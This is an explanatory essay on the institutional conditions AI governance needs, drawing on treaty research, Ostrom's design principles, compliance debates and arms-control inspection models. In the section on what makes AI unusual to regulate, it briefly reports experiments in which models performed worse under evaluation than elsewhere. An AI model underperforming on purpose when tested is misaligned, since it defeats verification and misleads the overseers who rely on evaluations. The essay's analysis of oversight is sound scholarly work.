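# The institutional conditions AI governance needs, and how its failures are diagnosed

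## What a governance regime is and what conditions it is said to need

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its instruments range from binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, to promises companies make about their own conduct. People who study these arrangements often explain their success or failure by the conditions overseers worked under, such as whether anyone could see what the companies were doing and whether breaches had consequences. This approach is older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from research on treaties.

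Those researchers call a lasting arrangement of this kind a regime. Most later writers start from the definition in Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which has four parts. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions to do or not do something, and procedures are the ways the parties make and carry out joint decisions. These form a regime when the parties come to expect one another to act on them. A bargain that lapses as soon as somebody's interests shift does not count. Krasner's example of such a bargain, taken from Robert Jervis, is the restraint that armies showed in the Korean War, such as not bombing certain sanctuaries. That restraint rested on short-term calculation, and the armies' behaviour changed when the calculation did.

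A regime can survive violations of its rules. States bug embassies and give their spies diplomatic cover, but they do it secretly, and Krasner takes this secrecy as a sign that they still accept the principle of protecting diplomats. By contrast, when groups seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval, they challenged the principle openly.

Krasner was writing about states, but the idea also applies to a national statute, a city ordinance or a set of company pledges. In this wider sense, a regime is a set of rules together with the bodies and procedures used to apply them.

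Some scholars doubted that regimes have any effect at all. Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, held that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interest changes, so the rules merely reflect the parties' interests and power. Most of the scholars in Krasner's volume took a middle position, that regimes can matter when parties acting separately would produce a result they all dislike. Strange's doubt is still relevant to AI rules, because a company that follows a rule may only be doing what it would have done anyway.

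### Adopting rules, complying with them and reducing the problem

Adoption means passing a law or signing a pledge. Compliance means following the rules. Effectiveness is how far a regime changes behaviour and reduces the problem that prompted it, compared with having no regime. By the mid-1990s, when Levy, Young and Zürn surveyed the research, scholars of environmental treaties had moved from asking how regimes form to asking what makes them effective. They soon found that compliance was a poor measure of effectiveness.

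In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2000) describes cases in which compliance was a poor measure of a rule's effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and almost nothing changed. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories were discharging less. Los Angeles, by contrast, failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, yet its days over the federal ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999. Raustiala credits the law with some of the improvement, though he allows that other factors may have played a part.

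Speed limits work in a similar way. Most drivers exceed them, but whether the limits are failing depends on how fast people would drive without them. Montana provided partial evidence when it replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. In the first months, most drivers hardly changed their habits, but a few drove much faster, and the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%.

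Each of these judgements depends on a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Raustiala defines effectiveness by behaviour alone, since the causes of a large problem are often impossible to untangle. That seems too modest for AI, because a rule can change behaviour without reducing the harm it was meant to address. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues made this point in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written around 2023, using the example of biological weapons. If what holds back an attacker is access to laboratories and raw materials, then developers could comply fully with strict limits on language models and the danger would remain about the same. The example may have aged, since models have become far more capable, but it is still worth asking, as they did, whether compliance at a feasible cost would reduce the harm.

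### Six candidate conditions

Fuel is a necessary condition for driving a car, because the car won't run on an empty tank, however good the engine. It is not a sufficient condition, which would guarantee the result, because a car with a full tank still won't start if its battery is dead. Lack of fuel, however, is sufficient to keep the car from running. In the same way, calling something a necessary condition for a governance regime means claiming that the regime will always fail without it. This is a strong claim, because a single regime that succeeded without the condition would refute it.

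Six conditions cover most of what people say AI rules need.

*Information access* is an overseer's power and practical ability to obtain the facts it needs. Without it, an overseer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one or know where to look.

*Verification* is checking, by someone other than the regulated party, that its claims of compliance are true. It differs from information access because the information may come from a party with a reason to distort it. Where nobody checks, a party can file a false report without penalty, which puts honest parties at a disadvantage. The whaling quotas illustrate this too. Raustiala notes later evidence that the Soviet Union falsified its catch data and may have gone well over its quota, so part of that nearly perfect compliance existed only in the reports. With AI models, what an outsider can verify depends on the level of access. *Position: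 Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) distinguishes between testing a model's behaviour, reading its developer's documents, and having access close to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

*Enforceability* is the ability to impose consequences that make breaking the rules a bad choice. If a breach is profitable and goes unpunished, the parties most tempted to cheat will do so, and their competitors will feel pressure to follow.

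*Scope* is the set of actors, systems and events that the rules legally cover. A gap in scope defeats a regime by leaving harmful conduct lawful.

*Capacity* is the staff, skill, money and tools an overseer has for using its powers. An agency without them can have strong legal powers and never use them. Guha and colleagues judged that no US agency was then well placed or resourced to audit AI systems, so if the law had required submission to government audits, nobody in government could have carried them out.

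*Shared interest* means that each party would be better off under the rules than without them. The textbook example is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A regime can help in such cases, but Krasner argues that it cannot when each side is trying to maximise its lead over the other, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other and there is nothing to agree on. He cites Jervis's observation that regimes are scarce in military security, which comes closest to this situation.

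All six conditions are hypotheses, and there are reasons to doubt that every one is necessary in every case. Shared interest seems essential for a treaty, since states bind themselves only by consent, but a legislature can impose a rule on a company that loses by it. Raustiala points out that when governments must all agree, they tend to set standards they can easily meet, which produces high compliance but little change.

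Enforceability is the most disputed of the six conditions. One school of treaty scholars holds that most breaches are not calculated and have causes that punishment would not cure, so it favors managing compliance instead. The rival school replies that this works only where the temptation to cheat is small, and that demanding rules need penalties. The temptation is probably not small in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes how a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

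Tools for grading AI policy already include these conditions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies on, among other things, whether an oversight body has dedicated funding and expertise, and it gives enforceability a weight of 16.67%. Weighting is a reasonable way to compare documents, but it fits necessary conditions poorly. If enforcement is necessary, a high mark for coordination between agencies should not make up for a zero on enforcement, as it can in a weighted total.

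### How the conditions depend on each other

Imposing a fine requires proving a breach, which in turn requires information and staff who can read it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) draws a similar chain from the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom accountability requires that others can observe what an actor does, that a competent body can make the actor justify it, and that this body can impose consequences if the justification is poor.

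How well a fine deters a breach depends on the regulator's chance of discovering and proving it. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. If the regulator has an even chance of discovering and proving the breach, the expected fine is $50 million, so running the test is cheaper. If the chance is one in ten, the expected fine is $10 million, and a developer that cares only about money skips the test. The legislature could respond by raising the fine above $200 million, or by hiring enough skilled investigators to push the chance above one in five. If the chance is zero, no fine is large enough. Real companies also care about their reputation, but skipping the test damages it only if somebody finds out.

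Capacity affects the chain at more than one point. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes systems that are technically transparent, with everything the law requires disclosed, but that the regulator in charge still cannot understand. Better disclosure rules would do little to help the regulator understand them.

Scope and information depend on each other. An overseer can usually demand documents only from those the rules cover, and lawmakers can set the scope sensibly only if they know what would fall inside and outside it. Some AI rules set it by compute, the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in operations. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, meant to catch frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of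 the Claude models it released that year fell below the threshold. These included some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures, and lawmakers had been setting the threshold without information that only developers had. Developers usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, which adds that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold a tenth as high.

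Because these conditions depend on one another, they tend to go missing together. An agency with no money will often lack information and proof as well, so it can be hard to tell which absence caused the regime to fail. The failure of a regime that lacked a condition is therefore weak evidence that the condition was necessary.

### What makes AI an unusual thing to regulate

AI regulators depend on what companies tell them even more than regulators of drugs or aircraft do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to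 develop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues for publishing more data, and begins by conceding that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs.

Letting an outsider in solves only part of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have little means of checking METR's judgement.

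Some of the knowledge that overseers lack does not exist anywhere. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or give the numerical reliability guarantees that older safety-critical industries provide. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. Even an overseer with full access to a developer's documents and systems would face these gaps, which limit verification in ways that law alone cannot fix.

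Software is also easy to copy. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can modify the model and run it where the developer can't see. A regulator can fine the developer but cannot recall the copies. Rules are much easier to enforce when the weights stay private, because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Development is also concentrated in two countries. In 2024, about 65% of notable new models came from the United States and 24% from China, according to figures cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That concentration makes monitoring easier, but it also means that an international regime depends heavily on two rival governments finding a shared interest.

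The same few general-purpose AI models underlie products in medicine, finance and education, so a single fault can appear in many places at once, and no one regulator sees all of them. When harm follows, responsibility may lie with the developer, the firm that built the product, the organisation that deployed it or the user, and a regulator has to identify who is responsible before it can penalise them.

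AI also changes faster than law. Major legislation usually takes years to draft and bring into force, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Rules that name a technical quantity go out of date fastest. Compute thresholds, for example, are based on the assumption that capability comes from large training runs, but developers now also improve their models by using more compute when a model answers, and better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute. A law whose scope was right when it passed can be out of date before an agency has hired the people to apply it.

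## How analysts use necessary conditions to explain failure

Analysts usually explain a regime's failure by comparing the regime with a list of conditions that a working one should meet. If the list includes staff who can understand technical reports, and the agency had none, that lack is a candidate cause. The strength of the explanation depends on where the list came from and whether other regimes have succeeded without such staff.

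### Benchmarks from treaties and common resources

The political scientists Peter Haas, Robert Keohane and Marc Levy drew up one well-known list of three conditions in 1993, at the end of a book of case studies on environmental institutions. Governments must feel enough *concern* about the problem to accept the burden of acting. They need a good *contractual environment*, in which they can make agreements and trust one another to keep them. Finally, the governments themselves, rather than an overseer who checks on them, need the *capacity* to do what they have promised.

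Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) claim in *The Study of International Regimes* that a low level of concern, capacity or contracting is enough on its own to cause failure, so a regime has to raise whichever is low. The European acid rain regime raised concern, partly by creating scientific working groups and forums where governments could embarrass those that lagged behind. The International Monetary Fund tries to raise capacity by helping governments reform their policies and institutions. Trade among rich countries after the Second World War may have needed only better contracts, because concern and capacity were already high.

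The contributors to the 1993 book derived these conditions more or less inductively from seven case studies. The same cases cannot also test the conditions, and Levy and colleagues asked for more systematic work. Haas later made a looser claim on the blog *Duck of Minerva*. He wrote that more countries comply with treaties when independent scientists supply impartial data on compliance and international institutions supervise good verification. Because he claimed only that such data and verification help, a treaty that worked without independent scientists would not refute him.

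Elinor Ostrom's design principles have been tested much more fully. Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that manage a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system, and in 1990 she proposed eight features that the long-lasting arrangements seemed to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies relevant to the principles and took from them 77 cases described in enough detail to code. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven items. For each case, they recorded which items were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. If a study did not mention an item, they left it blank.

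The table gives their counts, with percentages worked out from them.

| Design principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 (94%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 26 (85%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
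| Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 (93%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 (76%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 28 (93%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Government accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
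| Several nested layers of organisation | 27 of 31 (87%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Each item was more common in successful communities than in failed ones. The link was statistically significant at the 5% level for ten items and at the 10% level for nested layers. Cox and colleagues also rated all 91 studies from one to five on how far they supported the principles. The average was 3.73, but purely theoretical essays averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism of Ostrom therefore came from argument, and little from fieldwork.

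Mark Bovens defines accountability by three conditions: information, debate and consequences. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three when it regulates medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, questions manufacturers through advisory committees, and can order recalls. Courts that use the sentencing program COMPAS do worse. The vendor's trade secrets block information, and neither the vendor nor the court system has to justify errors before any regular forum, although some jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools. The comparison is useful, but it can't test Bovens's conditions, because a body that imposes no consequences is not accountable by his definition. Whether accountable regimes reduce harm more than others is a separate question that needs evidence.

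Oran Young, who co-wrote the 1995 survey, later developed an approach he called institutional diagnostics. The analyst first asks what sort of problem it is, who the parties are and what they want, and then works out which conditions matter, rather than starting from a general list. When everyone gains by following a common standard, such as an agreed radio frequency, nobody has much reason to cheat, so penalties hardly matter. In fishing, monitoring is the hard part because most of the catch happens far out of sight. *Intergovernmental Institutions* (2020), a review of a decade of research, likewise found that institutions work better when their design fits their political and economic setting. Young's approach avoids treating every problem alike, but it makes an explanation harder to refute, because an analyst who chooses the relevant conditions after seeing the failure will always find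 one that was missing.

### Lists made for AI

Tony Rost, who wrote *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses six dimensions from political theory and treats each as a necessary condition for legitimate authority:

- *legitimacy*, which means giving reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept;
- *accountability*, as Bovens defines it;
- *corrigibility*, which means that somebody outside can correct or stop the AI system;
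- *non-domination*, which means that people can challenge decisions that affect them;
- *subsidiarity*, which means deciding things at the lowest level able to handle them;
- *institutional resilience*, which means that the arrangement degrades gracefully under stress.

Rost alone rated six arrangements on every dimension, giving 36 ratings on a four-point scale, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to check. A bigger problem for explaining failure is that the study has no separate measure of outcome. The ratings measure how well each arrangement meets the dimensions, not whether it reduced any harm, so they cannot show that a regime lacking one of the dimensions will fail at its job.

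*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, by Zeynep Engin and colleagues, lists six "ability conditions". A governing institution must be able to use digital systems, understand them, inspect them independently, contest what their operators claim, enforce rules on them, and adapt as they change. Engin and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they argue from earlier literature and examples, without a dataset. Their best example is Basel II, a set of international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators lacked the technical skill to judge whether the models did what the banks said, and this gap became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008. Basel II makes it plausible that a regime can fail in this way, but one failure cannot show that every regime without such skill will fail.

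The third recent list, from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), gives five conditions that mark a failure of coordination, while the other lists describe what success needs. The first four describe a prisoners' dilemma with any number of actors, in which each chooses between restraint and pursuing its own advantage at the others' expense. The fifth is an obstacle to enforcing an agreement.

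Part of this can be proved mathematically. If each actor always does better by pursuing advantage, and everyone would gain from universal restraint, then in a single round universal pursuit is the only equilibrium, the only outcome from which no actor gains by changing course alone. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed the reverse, that both conditions must hold whenever a game has this bad outcome as its only equilibrium. The November 2026 version corrects this. The reverse holds when the actors are identical, but it can fail when they are unequal, as a leading AI developer and a struggling rival surely are.

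Dasdan then asks when cooperation can last if the game is repeated. In the simplest arrangement, everyone cooperates until an alarm reveals a breach, and from then on nobody does. This holds together exactly when, for every actor,

(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v

Here G is what the actor gains in one period by cheating while the others cooperate, and v is how much better off it is per period under full cooperation than under none. ψ is the chance that a breach is detected, and δ is how much the actor values the next period relative to the present one. Suppose cheating brings in three times the yearly benefit of cooperation, and each actor values next year at 90% of this year. The left side is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the right side is 0.9 × ψ, so the chance of detection must be at least one in three. If that chance is zero, the arrangement collapses whenever anyone can gain by cheating. Some ability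 to detect breaches is therefore strictly necessary under the model's assumptions, which include no false alarms and no penalties other than the end of cooperation.

Proof-checking software has confirmed the theorems, but it cannot confirm that AI development has these payoffs, a claim Dasdan describes as argued and not derived. The paper also scores problems on a "Tragedy Index", which gives AI governance 3,981 and climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry 1,000 each. These scores are less precise than they look because they are calculated from Dasdan's own grades. Each of the five conditions gets a grade from 1 to 4, worth 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points, and the index is the geometric mean of those points. AI governance scores about four times higher than the other problems because its average grade is 3.6 and theirs is 3.

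Of these lists, only Ostrom's has been tested across dozens of cases. Haas, Keohane and Levy drew theirs from seven. The lists made for AI rest mainly on judgement, except for the conditions Dasdan deduces. That does not make them wrong, but an analyst who finds that an AI regime lacks one of their conditions has found only a possible cause of failure, and still has to show that its absence contributed to the failure.

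### Testing whether a condition is necessary

The way to test whether a condition is necessary is to look at successes, because a single success without the condition refutes the claim. Some scholars of international relations once held that a regime could hardly work without a dominant state to enforce it. In 1995, Levy and colleagues reported that regimes had formed and worked without one.

We learn much less from failed regimes than from successful ones about whether a condition is necessary. If inspectors are necessary, we would expect a regime without them to fail, but we would also expect this if inspectors merely help, or if they make no difference and most regimes fail anyway. A regime that had inspectors and still failed shows that inspectors are not sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

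Rules that fit local conditions are the only item in the table that passes this strict test. All 20 successes had them, but so did five failures, so they were not sufficient. Cox and colleagues found the strongest support for a different item, monitors who are users or answer to them, with about twelve supporting cases for every case against. But two successful communities lacked such monitors. The ratio counts each failure without the item as support, so it measures how closely the item and success go together, not whether the item is necessary.

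The result for local fit deserves some caution too. It rests on 30 of the 77 cases, because the studies of the other 47 gave too little information. A researcher who knows that an irrigation system has lasted for centuries may also find it easy to describe its rules as well suited to the place.

The row on sanctions matters most for AI, since four of the 17 successes lacked graduated sanctions. Those four may have had other punishments, because the item covers only penalties that rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. Some communities seem to manage with very little punishment. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, where villagers share water sources, a researcher found that people preferred spending time negotiating consensus to imposing sanctions. The most successful village also had savings clubs, church groups and frequent, cheerful public gatherings. AI developers competing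 for customers have no such ties, so these villages are weak evidence that AI rules could do without penalties.

Real cases often fall between success and failure, and a single exception may be a coding mistake. Qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, deals with this by measuring how nearly a condition is necessary. The analyst gives each case a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the condition is present (X) and another for how fully the regime succeeded (Y). The consistency of the claim that X is necessary for Y is then

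Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

where min(X, Y) is the smaller of a case's two scores and Σ means adding up over all cases. Suppose three regimes score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 for verification, and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 for success. The smaller scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.8. The success scores add up to 2.0, so consistency is 0.9. The third regime pulls the figure below 1, because it succeeded more than its level of verification should have allowed. When every score is 0 or 1, the measure is simply the share of successes that had the condition, which is what the table's middle column shows.

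Analysts commonly accept a condition as necessary when its consistency is 0.9 or more. Seven of the eleven items would pass this test, including government acceptance of the users' right to organise, which was present in just over 90% of the successes. But it was also present in 65% of the failures. If a condition is present in every case, its score X is always 1, so the smaller of X and the outcome score Y is always Y, and consistency is exactly 1 whatever the condition is. Nearly every treaty regime has a written text, so nearly every successful one does too, and "having a written text" would pass as a necessary condition even though the result is uninformative. Failures help show how common a condition is in general, and therefore whether passing the test is informative.

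A Bayesian calculation makes the same point in numbers. Imagine that an analyst has found five successful regimes, all with independent inspectors, and began by thinking it equally likely that inspectors are necessary and that they are irrelevant. If they are necessary, all five successes were certain to have them. If they are irrelevant, successes have them as often as any other regime. When 60% of regimes have inspectors anyway, the chance that all five would is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. The probability that inspectors are necessary then rises from 50% to

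1 / (1 + 0.078) ≈ 0.93

or about 93%. When 90% of regimes have them anyway, the chance of five out of five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the probability rises only to 1 / 1.59, or about 63%. The analyst would need about 24 successes in a row, instead of five, to reach 93%.

Even the 93% is too high, because the calculation ignores the possibility that inspectors help without being necessary. In that case, successful regimes would have inspectors more often than other regimes do. If 90% of successes would have them for that reason, finding inspectors in five out of five successes again raises the probability that they are necessary to only 63%. Few AI governance regimes are old enough to count as successes, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields, and its value depends on how similar those fields are to AI.

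### From a missing condition to a cause

To diagnose a failure soundly, an analyst must define it, find the missing condition, trace how that condition's absence led to the failure, ask whether supplying it would have changed the result, and test rival explanations. The treaties against oil pollution from tankers are a fairly complete example. For years they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea in normal operation. Later rules also required new tankers to have certain equipment.

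Analysts define the failure first because different failures have different causes. The limits on discharges from ships could have failed because states refused to sign the agreement, because shipowners ignored the limits, or because the limits were too weak to protect the sea even if everyone obeyed them. They failed mainly because crews did not comply.

To find the missing condition, an analyst has to check how each condition is met, not just whether it is present. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal, Jylachitti and Dhulikhel, that both had hired guards. In Jylachitti the users paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid them, the users had no say, and people were beginning to take too much timber. An analyst who checked only for "monitoring" would have marked both forests as having it and missed this difference.

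The next step is to trace the mechanism by checking whether the missing condition affected people's decisions in the way the explanation says. Ship crews, for example, could discharge oil far from land with little risk of being caught, so the discharge limits gave them little reason to change. Without this step, analysts can mistake which of two correlated things caused the other. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition. The study concluded that villages tended to hire guards once their forest was already in trouble.

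Newer tanker rules supplied the missing condition. They required equipment that an inspector could see in port, so compliance was far easier to verify. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whose work Levy and colleagues report, found that rules aimed at shipbuilders worked better than rules aimed at ship operators. This comparison is close to a natural experiment because the same regime dealt with the same problem before and after the change. Analysts usually have to rely on a thought experiment instead, reconstructing what the parties would have done at particular decisions.

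Supplying a condition that seems to be missing can also achieve nothing. Governments used to take years to ratify changes to the tanker rules. Under a procedure that took effect in 1983, changes enter into force automatically after 16 months unless enough states object. States seem to have responded by passing only very weak changes. Their unwillingness to accept stricter rules lay behind the slow ratification, which had looked like the obstacle.

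Often the strongest rival explanation is that powerful parties do not want the institution to work. Levy and colleagues point out that such parties sometimes design an institution to fail, in which case its small budget or lack of inspectors results from what they want. More money would not help for long, because the same parties would find another way to weaken the institution. A condition may also be missing because supplying it would cause other harm. In Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of arms control, for example, inspections that would verify a deal can also expose military secrets. In the tanker case, rival explanations include a series of accidents that kept up public pressure and an American threat to impose its own rules on ships entering US ports. These explain well why states adopted stricter standards, but less well why equipment rules worked better than discharge limits,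 so verification remains a good part of the explanation.

### Whether rules need penalties

The two schools of treaty scholars that disagree about enforceability made their cases in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that most breaches are not deliberate. They thought nobody could measure how often states comply in general. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for decades but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no sensible formula for weighing one record against the other. A general tendency to comply is therefore an assumption. They thought it was reasonable because governments lack the resources to reassess every obligation every day, officials follow rules once they are in place, and states negotiate treaties to suit their interests.

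Chayes and Chayes argue that states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to carry it out, or social or economic conditions have changed. Fining or embargoing such a state would not help it comply, and sanctions are costly and hard to organise. They favour settling disputes over meaning, giving technical and financial help, and making every party's conduct visible. If they are right, a regime with clear rules, capable parties and good information could succeed without penalties, so enforceability would not be a necessary condition.

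Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that treaty compliance was high and punishment rare, but thought this proved little. They imagine a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because both orchestras make few mistakes, but the one that rehearses less may be playing easier pieces. States, too, choose treaties they expect to keep. Chayes and Chayes had offered this as a reason to expect compliance, and Downs and colleagues used it to argue that compliance is weak evidence about enforcement.

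They argued that what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

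Their historical evidence is suggestive. The SALT II arms agreement had no real enforcement, but it also let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, much as they had planned. The old GATT trade system used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose procedures authorise retaliation automatically unless every member objects. Some breaches were also plainly deliberate and can't be explained by ambiguous wording or a shortage of funds. After the great powers signed the Washington naval treaty in the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

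Some cases also count against the claim by Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need penalties. The START agreement cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% and had no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and that the country might have disarmed anyway. That may be true, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders explain away each deep agreement without penalties. Shallow treaties can also deepen. The first rules to protect the ozone layer, the Baltic and the Mediterranean were far too weak, as Levy and colleagues observe, yet each regime tightened them as knowledge of the problem improved. Where deep rules and strong penalties appear together, it may be because governments that are serious about a problem ask for both.

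On balance, the evidence suggests that not every regime needs penalties, though rules that demand a lot from the parties may still need them. The two sides disagree less about verification. Chayes and Chayes favour openness partly because a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating, whether or not it is punished. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

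The dispute affects how to interpret compliance with AI rules. Suppose a law without penalties requires developers to publish their safety plans, and all of them do. If they were already publishing such plans, the law was shallow, and analysts cannot infer from their compliance whether a law that forced them to delay a profitable model would work without penalties.

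## Arms control: why inspections are often refused

People who disagree about penalties assume that somebody can discover a breach, but between military rivals this is often the hardest part to arrange. States have made only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a book about why rivals sometimes cooperate. Such agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states.

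*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals often have a shared interest in a deal, because two states that spend heavily just to stay level could both save money by staying level with fewer weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for the lack of deals, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping the rules. A team that searches a military base for banned missiles also learns things that would help in an attack on the base.

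### How much a deal must reveal, and how much it can

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either takes costly action, such as an invasion or a matching build-up, or proposes how to divide what the two states dispute. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the proposal, and then whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ. Success becomes known at once, because a state with new weapons wants its rival to take them into account. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ.

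In a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms and the other state agrees not to arm. If the monitoring state discovers cheating, the better terms end and the two states go back to the arms race or war that they would have had without a deal. The arming state will not cheat in secret as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right side, the temptation to cheat, is the gain G multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost. G is how much better off the state would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished. On the left, S is the surplus, or how much better off the two states together are under the deal than under the punishment. It is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because arming succeeds or because it fails and the monitoring state detects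 it. As in Dasdan's condition, δ is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one.

Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 4, G is 8, k is 0.1, and an attempt to arm has a 20% chance of success. Then the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.42. The left side is 0.95 × 4 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.76 + 3.04τ, so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least 22%. Now suppose better technology doubles the chance of success to 40%, while the value of being punished stays the same for both states. The right side rises to 2.94, the left side becomes 1.52 + 2.28τ, and the chance of detection must be at least 62%.

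Detection matters less when the prize is small. If G were 4.5 and the chance of success 20%, the condition would hold even if τ were zero. The state would lose its reward as soon as its arming succeeded, and that loss alone would make cheating a bad choice.

There is also an upper limit on openness. The more the inspectors see, the better the monitoring state would do in a war that made use of their knowledge. Call the value of such a war to the monitoring state W(τ). The deal must give the monitoring state at least this much, or it will attack. The arming state has an alternative too, which is to throw the inspectors out and arm openly, and the deal must be worth at least as much as that. Both states can be satisfied only if

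1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

N is what the arming state's position is worth once it has the new weapons, and V is what that position is worth if the deal has ended and the weapons are not ready. The 1 stands for the present period, which the two states have already divided between them. The right side is everything they have to share over all periods. The highest τ that satisfies this condition is the most openness a deal can have. If it is lower than the level of detection needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

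In the example, the states have 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units to share. Suppose the punishment is a war worth 10 to the monitoring state and 6 to the arming state, which leaves the surplus of 4. V is then 6, and N is 6 + 8 = 14. When arming has a 20% chance of success, the deal holds as long as inspections do not raise the monitoring state's value from war above about 12.5. At 40%, the limit falls to about 10.9. So when a state can arm faster, a deal needs more openness but fails at a lower level of harm from it. These figures keep the punishment fixed, but in the full model, inspections that make war more attractive to the monitoring state also change the punishment, which raises the required detection further.

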